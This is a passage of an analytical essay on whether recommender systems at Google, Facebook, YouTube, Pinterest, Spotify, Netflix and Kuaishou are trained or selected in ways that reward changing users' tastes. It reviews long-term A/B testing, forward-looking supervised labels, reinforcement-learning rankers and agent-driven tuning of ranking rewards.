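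Cunningham and colleagues also report that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. When several platforms gave some users a chronological feed for months or years, those users spent much less time there and were less likely to return. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In a later three-month experiment, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

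Companies thus have long-term evidence in favour of engagement ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking works by changing tastes. Showing people more of what they already like would also bring them back. Jonathan Stray, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argued in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. The normal feeds in these experiments also used many signals besides predicted engagement, so engagement ranking may not account for the whole result.

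Judging each version by how many of its original users return removes the incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, because every user who leaves lowers the version's score. Companies can still miss such losses. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026) warn that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet reduce total value because users leave. They propose a way to estimate both effects from a short test.

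### How Google measured changes in its users

Google has documented how it measured the effect of its search ads on people's later behaviour and then used the results to redesign the product. People who see many poor ads may learn to ignore them, which Google calls ads blindness, while good ads can make people more willing to click, which it calls ads sightedness.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google separates these learned changes from the immediate effect of showing different ads. The simplest method is to run an A/B test for a long time and then give both groups the same version. Any remaining difference in how the groups click must come from what they saw earlier.

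This method produces no result until the test is over, so Google added another group. The first group sees the new version every day. The added group also sees the new version, but Google picks new members for it each day from a large pool of people who almost always see the old one. On any given day both groups see the same version, but only the first has had time to be changed by it.

The daily redraw resembles context swapping. If Google chose versions by the results of the redrawn group alone, a version would get almost no credit for lasting changes in users, because the people it affected would return to the pool the next day. Google wanted to count those changes, so it measured them by the difference between the groups.

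Across ten changes to how many ads Google showed or how it ranked them, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes this shift to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked. Google measured quality by the ad's relevance and by the page it led to. It then built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measurements, and used it to set objectives for its ad system.

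In 2011 Google changed the formula that ranks ads to account for the long-term effect of showing each one. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. Short-term tests might have favoured more ads. In this case, considering long-term effects led the company to treat its users better.

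This is strong evidence that an outer loop can reward a company for changing how users behave. But the change may be more in what users know than in what they want, since someone can learn that the ads are usually useful without acquiring a new taste. The measurements were also averages over whole groups, and there were only a few data points, each from a study that usually lasted about three months. Google was selecting general rules about ads and had far too little data to learn a separate strategy for each person.

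A platform could use the same method to find out whether its feed changes tastes. After a long test, it would give both groups the same feed and compare what they chose. That feed would have to ignore what happened during the test, as a random one would, because an ordinary ranker uses each person's history and might show the groups different items even if their tastes were the same.

### How strong is the selection?

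In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They estimate that a platform with over ten million monthly users runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. These typically last between three days and three months. Only a small share can run for very long, because long tests are expensive and teams tend to stop those with very good or very bad early results.

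The participants agreed that a change which helps in the short run seldom hurts in the long run. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases, so a longer test seldom changes which version wins. But if the same rate held for 10,000 launch decisions, the later results would reverse 500 of them. Two weeks is also long enough for some changes in users to affect the two-week decision.

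Effects on retention often take longer to appear. According to the workshop, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. If the effect grows along a simple exponential curve, a two-week test captures only about 28% of it. A version with a small benefit from changing users could therefore lose to one with a larger immediate benefit, even if the first would be worth more in the end.

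The known reversals often involve low-quality content. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. Removing the terms that demoted clickbait and pages full of ads had the largest effect. After a month the group was more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

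In these cases, selecting for later results worked against clickbait. Users may have lost trust, as the clickbait user does in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, but activity figures alone can't confirm this. Companies may also find it hard to act on such results. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Hendrix that it is difficult to persuade people to accept worse figures now for a benefit that takes two years to appear.

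Freitas-Groff's point about noisy effects applies less to an average over millions of people than to a learner trying to work out what changes one person. If a test has ten million users in each group, and about half return on a given day, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.06 percentage points. Pinterest has run tests of this size. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, which measured whether people returned to items they had saved.

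Finding the best settings is much harder than comparing two versions. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms often want to know which weights in the ranking formula would maximise retention, but have no agreed way to find out. Experiments can test only a small part of the possible combinations of weights. Past records cover more, but people who comment a lot may return more often for reasons unrelated to what the recommender showed them.

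A choice between two versions also conveys at most one bit of information. Ten thousand such choices convey at most 10,000 bits, too few to specify even a yes-or-no decision for each of a million users. Training a ranker on billions of clicks can produce far more detailed behaviour. A/B tests could favour a higher weight on comments, for example, which would affect each user's feed differently. But they are unlikely to produce anything like the three-phase strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation unless one of the tested versions already contains it.

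Finally, selection can favour a change in tastes only if some versions change tastes more than others, in a direction that improves the results. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect attitudes such as polarisation or well-being enough for typical experiments to measure. Small effects could still add up over many launches, because each winning version becomes the starting point for the next test. But they would have to keep pushing tastes in the same direction, and other differences between versions also affect which one wins.

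### Automated outer loops

Companies have partly automated this search for years. Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* (2018) describes tuning the parameters that link several predictive models into a final recommendation. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose which settings to test next, so it needs fewer experiments, each of which may take a week or longer. *Combining online and offline tests to improve News Feed ranking* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) added a simple simulator, which made it possible to tune up to 20 parameters with as few as 40 live tests. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method from Meta that combines quick and slow experiments and is designed explicitly to improve long-term outcomes.

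Automation doesn't always lengthen the horizon. The system in *ACT* (2025) can choose new ranking weights every day, but it compares them using estimates from recorded data. Like retraining, this gives a set of weights no credit for how it would change users after launch. *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the shopping platform Shopee that does use live results, but over short periods. A language-model agent helps to adjust seven ranking parameters in four-hour cycles, mainly to increase sales. In one market, the settings it found raised sales per user by 4.15% in a later seven-day A/B test. A change in a shopper improves the four-hour results only if it leads to a purchase almost at once, while the seven-day test allows somewhat more time.

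At YouTube, the outer loop can change what the ranker trains on. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that proposes changes to the ranker and tests them on recorded data. Another agent picks the most promising changes for live experiments and uses the results, which take days or weeks to arrive, to decide what to try next. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the results. The system runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers do the work by hand.

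In one case, the agents tuned four settings of the ranker's reward using live results alone. In two weeks they found a combination that improved both main measures, which engineers had failed to do over several months. The gain across YouTube was 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.08%. The ranker trains by reinforcement learning, so any incentive to change users wouldn't come only from the outer loop. But the example shows that selection on live results can change the training objective, and that gains of a few hundredths of a percent are enough to guide that selection.

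Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos, has a similar system. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that propose weights for combining a ranker's predictions, schedule A/B tests and record what they learn. The goals can include the number of daily users and long-term retention. The agents keep a pool of the best settings found so far and base new proposals on them, much as population-based training copies its best learners. A person has to review each test before it starts.

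These agents also weaken the argument from limited information, because that argument applies to blind selection among random variants. A language model already contains a good deal of information about people, and YouTube's agents can search user logs for signals that predict later engagement. An agent could therefore propose a reward that favours habit-forming videos without first going through thousands of failed experiments. The published examples are more ordinary. In one, the agents found that videos people share tend to have higher watch time.

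The closest counterpart to population-based training comes from Pinterest. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes language-model agents that directly edit the learned parameters of a model that selects candidate items. In one set of searches, the agents could alter 2,128 parameters. Pinterest then tested each edited model on about ten million users for about a week. The outer loop acts on what the model has learned, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where simulated recommenders went through selection every ten steps. But Pinterest's agents first choose their edits by how well the model finds items in recorded data, and tests on live users then select among only a handful of finished models.

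## Is a supervised model still myopic when its label looks ahead?

A company can use ordinary supervised learning, without an outer loop, to train a ranker on later outcomes by including them in the label. The label could be the number of clicks over the rest of the session, or whether the user comes back within a week. An item's effect on those outcomes then counts in the ranker's training.

The algorithm and the horizon are therefore separate choices. Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a myopic policy. By contrast, *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes how Spotify used an ordinary regression model for its podcast recommendations to predict listening over the next 60 days. So if a platform says it uses supervised learning, we still need to know the label to tell whether its training rewards changing users.

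### One step of policy improvement

Consider items A and B again, with three visits. Suppose the logs come from a recommender that picked between them at random on every visit, and the label counts clicks on the current visit and all later ones.

| First item | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 1.475 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The later visits bring more clicks after B because these users have already acquired the taste for it. A supervised ranker that predicts this label accurately now ranks B first on all three visits, so the user sees B each time and clicks 1.8 times on average, compared with about 1.54 under random choice.

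In reinforcement learning, this is called a step of policy improvement. Let π be the policy that produced the logs, and define

Q(s, a) = the expected total reward if the system shows item a to a user in state s, and π makes all later choices

Each logged label is one noisy observation of Q, so a model trained to predict the label estimates Q. A system that ranks by this prediction shows the item with the highest estimated Q.

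If the estimates are right, the new policy does at least as well as π. If the system uses the new rule on the first visit only and then returns to π, the total can't fall, because the rule picks the first item that is best when π chooses the rest. Using the new rule on the second visit as well can't lower the total either, for the same reason, and so on until the new rule makes every choice.

One step may not reach the best policy, though, because the label scores each item by the clicks that followed under the old policy. Suppose the old recommender showed B on only 10% of visits. Users who saw B first mostly saw A afterward, so their new taste for B seldom led to clicks. The predicted total is 1.483 clicks for showing A first and 1.44 for showing B first. The ranker therefore keeps showing A to new users, but it learns to show B to anyone who has already seen B.

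The company then retrains on logs from this ranker, which include a few random showings of B to new users. After each one, the user saw B twice more, so the model now predicts about 1.8 clicks for B and 1.5 for A, and the next ranker picks B. Retraining on next-click labels would never have caused this switch. B would have won in the first round if the old policy had shown it on more than about 18% of visits.

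*Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that repeated improvement steps lead to an optimal policy when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Its method takes a single step. Platforms that use auction-based recommenders get most of their revenue from advertising, so they are reluctant to move far from a working policy without extensive experiments.

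*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) gives conditions under which a single step is enough to reach optimal behaviour, as it was with the random logs above. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared one step with many on simulated robots that learned from stored data. One step usually did better. With moderately good data for a hopping robot, it scored 83, while an iterative version of the same method scored 54. Repeated steps require estimates for policies that are less and less like the one that produced the data, and errors build up. The iterative methods did better on some tasks when the data came from random behaviour. The experiments involved robots rather than users, but the result is evidence against treating a supervised ranker with a long label as a weak substitute for reinforcement learning.

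### A sixty-day label at Spotify

Spotify already had a model that predicted whether a user would listen to a podcast if the app recommended it. It added a second model, trained on people who had discovered a given show more than 60 days earlier, to predict on how many later days in that period a new listener would return to the show. The recommender multiplies the two:

score = P(listen) × (1 + predicted later days of listening)

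Maystre and colleagues prove that a more general version of this formula is a policy improvement step under simplifying assumptions. In one test, each user received a single recommendation on the app's home screen. The policies agreed on the show for 37% of users. Among the others, the long-term version increased the time spent on the recommended show over 60 days by 81%, although fewer people tried the show. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a later version that updates its predictions from partial results instead of waiting the full 60 days. This version also increased listening time, by over 10% per recommendation shown, and led to slightly fewer discoveries.

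The Spotify method assumes that recommendations satisfy people in the long run by helping them form habits with particular shows, so training gives credit for a lasting change in behaviour. Much of that change may come from new information, in Freitas-Groff's sense, rather than a new taste. The label also covers only the recommended show, and the method assumes that recommending one show has no effect on listening to others. If a recommendation gave someone a taste for true crime in general, it would get no credit for the other true-crime podcasts they later heard.

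Spotify narrowed the label for statistical reasons. When Maystre and colleagues used all podcast listening over 60 days as the outcome, they couldn't distinguish the old policy from the new one even with 2.56 million recommendations. They would have needed over 120,000 times as much data to match the precision of their method. This is good evidence for Freitas-Groff's point about noise, at least for the effect of one recommendation on everything a person does afterwards.

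### How Pinterest chose what to reward

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, looks less far ahead. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company doesn't train directly on whether users return. Return visits are sparse and noisy as labels, and they happen so long after a recommendation that it is hard to tell which recommendation led to them. Users' interests also change, so a fixed substitute for retention can go out of date.

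They searched instead for behaviour within a session that predicts later return. They took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before a given day, and examined what those who were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks had done that day. About 4% of the low-activity users became this active. The researchers turned 174 basic measurements into roughly a thousand candidate signals and trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Given one user who became more active in this way and one who didn't, the model correctly identified which was which 65–70% of the time.

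Raw counts were misleading because people who see more Pins also click more. Wang and colleagues therefore divided each count by the number of Pins seen and compared the result with the user's own recent rate. After this adjustment, clicks and light browsing across many topics predicted less activity later, while saves, long chains of related Pins and deep engagement with varied content still predicted more.

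Wang and colleagues also found that saving a Pin or opening it for a closer look tended to come before longer sessions, and longer sessions before quicker returns. The median time to return was about 2.2 hours shorter for people whose sessions lasted over five minutes. They call this evidence "observational rather than causal". For example, planning a wedding might by itself lead someone to save many Pins, stay a long time and return the same evening.

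### Three rewards and their results

Pinterest's main reward adds up what the user does after opening a recommended Pin:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … until the session ends

Each r is the value of any save, download or screenshot at that step. The formula is the discounted sum from reinforcement learning, but Pinterest computes it from logs and uses it as a supervised label. The ranking score combines predictions of such labels with predictions of immediate actions. Engineers tune the weights on these predictions outside the ranker, aiming to improve retention without reducing immediate engagement.

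A second, negative reward penalises Pins that people open and leave almost immediately. The first version counted views shorter than one second. It improved the overall figures for the home feed, but retention trended downwards among less regular users, and activity elsewhere in the app fell. Pinterest then lowered the limit to half a second for these users and retuned the weights, and the trends became positive for both groups.

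The third reward is for what Pinterest calls use case adoption. Training gives double weight to examples in which a user engages with a Pin unlike any of their established interests. The label covers only the immediate response, so the ranker gets no credit for what a new interest brings later. Pinterest's staff chose the extra weight because they believe new interests keep people coming back. Designers can thus reward a ranker for broadening users' interests even when its label doesn't look ahead.

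The table gives the main A/B results. A session is successful if it has at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search.

| Reward | Part of the app | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Later downloads and screenshots | Home feed | Successful sessions +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% |
| Penalty for abandoned views, second version | Home feed | Successful sessions +0.16%, total time +0.35% |
| New interests | Home feed | Successful sessions +0.1%, weekly users with two or more kinds of use +0.18% |
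| Deeper sessions | Related Pins | Successful sessions +0.15% |
| Deeper sessions | Search | Searches that lead to a significant action +0.25% |
| Deeper sessions | Notifications | Successful sessions +0.14%, weekly users +0.11% |

Each home-feed test covered 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. In the last three rows, the comparison group's rankers predicted only immediate engagement, so these tests isolate the effect of a label that looks further ahead fairly well. They all measured activity rather than tastes. Pinterest has since deployed the method in all four parts of the app.

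Pinterest can now change its labels quickly. It stores each user's day as a sequence of events and calculates the rewards as it loads the training data, so getting from an idea to an experiment takes two days instead of about three weeks. Each training example includes the user's later activity on the same day, and Wang and colleagues say the system also makes multi-day rewards practical to explore. Pinterest could therefore lengthen its rankers' horizon without changing the learning algorithm, and outsiders would have no easy way to notice.

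### Rewarding a return within a week

Another Pinterest ranker, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, already uses a label that covers more than the day of the save. The label is positive if a user saves a Pin and then taps it in their collection within the following six days. Scrolling past the saved Pin counts only on the day of the save. The ranker predicts this outcome alongside clicks and saves, and the final formula gives it 1.27 times the weight of a save.

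In the two-month test, taps on saved Pins within the week rose by 1.18% per user, and the number of active users rose by 0.1%. People also saved more Pins about beauty, architecture and entertainment, which users often revisit, and fewer about finance and health. A longer label can therefore disadvantage content that people need only once.

People who revisited a saved Pin sooner were active on more days in the following month, which was one reason for choosing this label. But the paper acknowledges that active people may simply return sooner. Very active users also save more Pins, so they supply a disproportionate share of the positive labels.

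### Proxy rewards at Netflix

Netflix wants members to keep their subscriptions, but *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls it impractical to optimise for retention alone. The paper uses a proxy reward calculated from how a member responds to a recommended title, such as whether they play it, finish it and give it a thumbs-up. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) also describes plays and thumbs as Netflix's proxies for long-term retention.

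Pan and colleagues treat each recommendation as a contextual bandit problem, meaning a single decision made in a known situation. The reward includes finishing a series, which can take a member weeks, even though a bandit has no discount factor and so may look myopic. Netflix doesn't wait that long to retrain, so a separate model predicts the missing responses from those already observed, and the reward is calculated using both.

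*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft et al., 2026) describes a newer Netflix ranker built on a language model. It learns from past viewing with an ordinary supervised loss, but each example has a weight. Other models set the weights, partly by estimating how strongly each kind of engagement is associated with long-term outcomes such as returning to the service. Suppose 60% of plays by similar members are of one title and 40% are of another, and each play of the second has twice the weight. The weighted totals are 0.6 and 0.8, so the ranker learns to put the second title first.

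Reinforcement-learning methods improved results further in early experiments, but Li and colleagues kept the weighted loss because it was simpler, was more stable and needed less computation. They tested the ranker on about 10% of Netflix's traffic for four weeks, and its main online measure rose by a statistically significant 0.006%. The new ranker differed from the old one in several ways, so the test doesn't show how much the long-term weights contributed.

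A proxy gives less direct credit for changing users than a label that records the later outcome does. If a recommendation changed a member's tastes and kept them subscribed for years, training would reward it only for the responses the proxy counts. A title that prompted the same responses but no lasting satisfaction would get the same reward. Pan and colleagues often see models improve on the proxy but show no gain, or even a loss, in A/B tests. Engineers then revise the proxy and test again, and this outer loop helps choose the label.

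### Influencing users or selecting them?

Most lasting changes in preference take longer than a session. If the three visits in the example fell on different days, a label that stopped at the end of the session would again favour A. Pinterest's session reward could credit a Pin for putting someone in the mood to save more, or for starting a hobby that leads to downloads the same evening. It would give a Pin almost no credit for a change in political outlook that took months.

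Labels that cover a longer period leave more room for such changes, but they also make it easier to mistake selection for influence. Suppose loyal users return within a week 80% of the time and casual users 20% of the time, whatever they see. Loyal users make up 90% of those who click on item C and 10% of those who click on item D. The return rate is then 74% after a click on C and 26% after a click on D. A ranker that can't distinguish the two groups will favor C as if it brought people back, though neither item affects whether anyone returns.

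Choosing the logged recommendations at random prevents this error, which is why the 1.6 clicks for B in the example measure a real effect. Otherwise the ranker needs data on everything that affects both what people see and whether they return. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Google researchers reduced the problem by comparing users who visited equally often at the start and looking for behaviour that predicted more frequent visits five months later. But these users may still have differed in other ways, such as whether they had taken up a new hobby. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error can arise even when a company has recorded all the relevant facts, because common practices such as splitting a system into modules leave some of those facts out of the model.

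The size of the error depends on what people would have done anyway. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) cites an estimate that over 75% of click-throughs would have happened without the recommendation. Spotify avoided most of this problem by recommending shows that were new to the user. When it withheld the recommendations from some people, they were about a tenth as likely to discover the chosen show. Maystre and colleagues found that much of the listening to podcasts people already followed would have happened anyway.

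A ranker that makes this error shows casual users what loyal users like. This may shift the casual users' tastes as a side effect or drive them away, but the ranker isn't learning to change people for a later reward. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) warns that when some kinds of user leave faster than others, better retention in an A/B test can coexist with poor long-run results.

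A/B tests catch the simplest form of the error, because showing everyone item C would not raise the number who return. Pinterest's gains in active users therefore suggest that its longer labels capture some real influence on whether people come back. That influence could come entirely from Pins that suit existing tastes better. To find out whether the Pins also changed users' tastes, Pinterest would need a follow-up test like the one Google ran for its ads.

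## How far have platforms adopted reinforcement learning for ranking?

Wang and colleagues chose supervised labels for Pinterest partly because they consider reinforcement learning hard to deploy. It needs a lot of interaction data and has to choose among a huge number of items, and a reward designed for one part of an app may not suit another. Several companies have still used it since 2018, for tasks ranging from filtering notifications to choosing videos. In some of these systems the reward includes what users do days later, while in others it includes only the response to a single video.

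### Notifications at Facebook

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's platform for applied reinforcement learning, which replaced supervised models for filtering some push notifications. Those models predicted clicks and meaningful interactions, and Facebook combined the predictions in a weighted score. The score missed effects that appeared long after the decision and did not account for what the person would have done without the notification.

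The new system can either send a notification or drop it. A neural network estimates Q, the total future reward, for each action, and the system sends the notification if Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by enough. Activity on Facebook increases the reward, and each notification sent slightly reduces it. For a very active user, Q might be 5.2 for sending and 5.0 for dropping, so sending the notification adds only 0.2 to the estimated reward, no matter how likely the user is to click on it.

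At first the new policy did no better than the old one, but it outperformed it as Facebook retrained it daily on the results of its own decisions. A second policy, for people who manage Facebook pages, learned from several weeks of data. It improved daily, weekly and monthly activity without lowering the quality of notifications. Gauci and colleagues don't give a discount factor for either policy. They compared the new policies with older supervised systems that differed from them in several ways, so a myopic learner that accounted for what users would have done anyway might have achieved some of the same gains.

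Before training, Horizon checks whether the problem suits reinforcement learning by looking for a feature of the user's state that both responds to the system's actions and predicts reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew a similar path from a recommendation through the user's later interests to later clicks. The feature could also be something other than a taste, such as the number of notifications a person has already received that day, which may make them less likely to open another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that without any such sequential structure, reinforcement learning adds nothing to a supervised score.

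### Two systems at YouTube

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube system that chooses among millions of videos. It is one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranker selects what the user sees. REINFORCE makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Here the reward covers the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours, so the reward for a video shown in the morning can include viewing that afternoon but not the next week.

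Chen and colleagues' largest reported gain, a 0.85% rise in watch time, came from adapting the training to a system that shows several videos at once. Each experiment used the same reward for the old and new versions, so none measured what YouTube gained by looking hours ahead.

A second YouTube experiment did test the effect of a longer time horizon. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) introduces a method called SlateQ and describes a three-week trial on the YouTube home page. The researchers replaced the ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement and kept its inputs, network structure, and other predictions the same. Users who got the long-term version spent significantly more time engaged per session.

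Each training example for SlateQ covers two consecutive visits to the home page:

label = engagement now + γ^(Δt/c) × predicted value of the next page

Here Δt is the time between the visits, and c sets the time scale. Suppose a video brings 4 minutes of viewing now, the user returns two days later, and the next page has a predicted value of 10 minutes. With γ at 0.9 and c at one day, the label is 4 + 0.81 × 10 = 12.1 minutes. The prediction for the next page includes some of the value of the page after that, so a video can get credit for viewing that happens many visits later. The experiment capped each user's sequence at a fixed number of days.

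Both YouTube systems largely ignore the effects of videos that users see but don't click on. Chen and colleagues left these videos out of the policy's training and assumed that they don't influence the user. SlateQ learns a long-term value only for clicked videos and ranks each video by this value multiplied by the probability of a click.

This simplification can hide an incentive. In the three-visit example, seeing item B changes the user even if they don't click on it. Later visits then bring 1.4 clicks, compared with 1.0 after item A. SlateQ's ranking formula would score B at 0.4 × (1 + 1.4) = 0.96 and A at 0.5 × (1 + 1.0) = 1.0, so the recommender would show A, although always showing B brings more clicks. Similarly, the polarising strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation relied on showing users many articles they didn't click on. Neither YouTube system would give those showings full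 credit.

YouTube has since trained a ranker by reinforcement learning too, the one in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* whose reward language-model agents tuned.

### Return visits at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has deployed a system with a much longer horizon. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a policy to shorten the time until users next open the app. The policy doesn't choose videos directly. Other models predict eight responses, such as watch time, likes and comments, and the policy sets the weight of each prediction:

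score(video) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₈x₈

The x's are the predictions and the a's are the weights, each between 0 and 4. Facebook's 2018 formula had much the same form, but its engineers set the weights by hand. Kuaishou's policy chooses new weights every time a user requests more videos, and the system then shows the six videos with the highest scores.

The training objective is to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

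where each T is the gap between one session and the next. Cai and colleagues set γ to 0.95 per session, so a gap 14 sessions ahead still counts for about half as much as the first. They don't discount within a session, because otherwise the return would hardly count for decisions made early in a long one. The policy also gets some reward for immediate watch time and interactions.

Kuaishou compared the policy with a standard search method for ranking weights. The policy's advantage grew for about 100 days before levelling off at 0.45% more app openings and 0.2% more daily users, and Kuaishou then launched it fully. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the long horizon, but tests in a simulator built from the company's logs give some idea of it. Raising the discount factor γ from 0 to 0.9 cut the average time to return from 2.001 to 1.961 days. The policy counted the next return even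 with γ at 0, so this difference reflects only the value of looking beyond that return. Adding techniques to deal with noise, delay and differences between users cut the average further, to 1.892 days.

The policy sets only weights, so it can favour videos that draw comments from one user and long views from another, and change the mix over time, but it can't favour a political video for its politics. If videos that provoke comments gave some users a lasting taste for arguments, and these users then came back sooner, training would reward the policy for that change in taste. Kuaishou's system is therefore one of the clearest deployed examples of a long-horizon incentive. But users may also come back sooner because the app serves their existing tastes better, and the results can't show whether this or a change in taste is the cause.

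### Reinforcement learning for a single video

Kuaishou's newer recommenders also use reinforcement learning, but with a short horizon. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. Each video has a code of three tokens, and the model learns to produce the codes of videos the user is likely to want. The reinforcement-learning stage then works as follows:

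1. The model generates 512 videos for a user.
2. A second model, the reward model, scores each video. Its training labels are immediate responses such as clicks, likes and long views.
3. Training makes videos with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

In the third step, a video's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the group contained only item A, with a score of 0.5, and item B, with 0.4, their advantages would be +1 and −1. Training would favour A, just as next-click training does, because the calculation includes nothing that happens on the next visit. The model generates a code in three steps, but all three belong to one recommendation.

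In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC. They argue that these systems learn to match the scores of the ranker that supplies the reward, and do not optimise long-term reward. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Kuaishou's shopping recommender, which also gets its reward from a ranking model and serves over 400 million people a day.

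The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that can be trained on users' real responses instead of a reward model's scores. The system compares how long a user played a video with how long they played earlier videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch on this comparison get a reward of +1, videos that the user explicitly disliked get −1, and the rest get 0. Kuaishou chose playing time because it is closely related to total time in the app and to a seven-day measure of retention. Each reward still covers only one video, although engineers judge the whole system by longer-term results.

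The table summarises these systems and adds Spotify's podcast recommender. Maystre and colleagues analyse this recommender as a form of reinforcement learning, although Spotify trains it with ordinary regression.

| System | What the learned policy chooses | What it knows about the user | Reward | Time covered | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications | Send or drop | Features of the person and the notification | Activity, minus a cost per notification | Not stated; several weeks of data for page managers | More activity, no figures given |
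| YouTube candidates | Videos for the ranker to consider | Past videos, device and time | Clicks, watch time and other activity | 4–10 hours | Watch time +0.85%, from a better training method |
| YouTube home page (SlateQ) | Videos, through the ranker's scores | History and fixed attributes | Engagement | Up to a set number of days | More engaged time per session |
| Kuaishou retention | Eight ranking weights | Profile, history and the last three requests | Quick return, plus immediate responses | Many sessions, γ = 0.95 per session | App openings +0.45%, daily users +0.2% |
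| Spotify podcasts | A show | A purpose-built user representation | Later days of listening to that show | 60 days | Time on the recommended show +81% where the policies differed |
| OneRec | A video | Recent and long-term viewing | Predicted immediate responses | One video | Time in the main app +0.26% from this reward |
| OneRec-V2 | A video | Recent and long-term viewing | Playing time and dislikes | One video | Time in the main app +0.30% over the first OneRec |

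OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main video feeds in 2025, and all of them in its local services section. So knowing that a large platform "uses reinforcement learning" tells us little about whether it rewards lasting changes in users.

Platforms' general descriptions of their feeds are even less informative. For example, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), TikTok predicts likes, comments and viewing, and its main goals are retention and time spent. Such a description doesn't show whether the platform uses reinforcement learning to train any part of the system, or how long a period the rewards cover.

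The live results in the table measure activity, time or retention, not whether users' preferences changed. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues found that users watched 0.53% more videos but didn't spend significantly more time watching, and concluded that users were enjoying the service more. People might also watch more videos because they develop a new interest or because they find each video less satisfying. Chen and colleagues note that users' preferences shift all the time, and their model tracks these shifts, but they don't report whether the shifts differed between the experimental groups.

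### Why a system might miss a profitable strategy

Even when training rewards a change in preferences, the system may never learn how to cause one. The time users take to return to an app varies for reasons unrelated to recommendations. Cai and colleagues mention news events, weekends and differences in how active people already are. They therefore trained separate policies for very active and less active users, and divided the actual time to return by a predicted time.

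Suppose one user normally returns after 5 hours and another after 50. If the first returns after 4 hours and the second after 60, the ratios of actual to normal return time are 0.8 and 1.2. The policy can then learn from whether each user returned earlier or later than expected, instead of mostly from differences in how often people use the app.

Delay makes it harder to tell which recommendation mattered. *Save, Revisit, Retain* notes that a few days of use can include thousands of recommended items. According to the paper, no known reinforcement-learning system could handle this at Pinterest's scale while targeting return visits to saved items. Kuaishou partly avoids the problem by learning which weights lead people to return, so it doesn't have to assign credit to each video.

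Spotify's *Impatient Bandits* method and Pinterest's session rewards use partial results, which can shorten the wait for feedback, but training then gives no credit for changes in taste that don't show up in these early results. In Spotify's data, some podcasts keep their listeners much better than others in the same category, so a system could do well by finding these podcasts without learning to change anyone's wider tastes.

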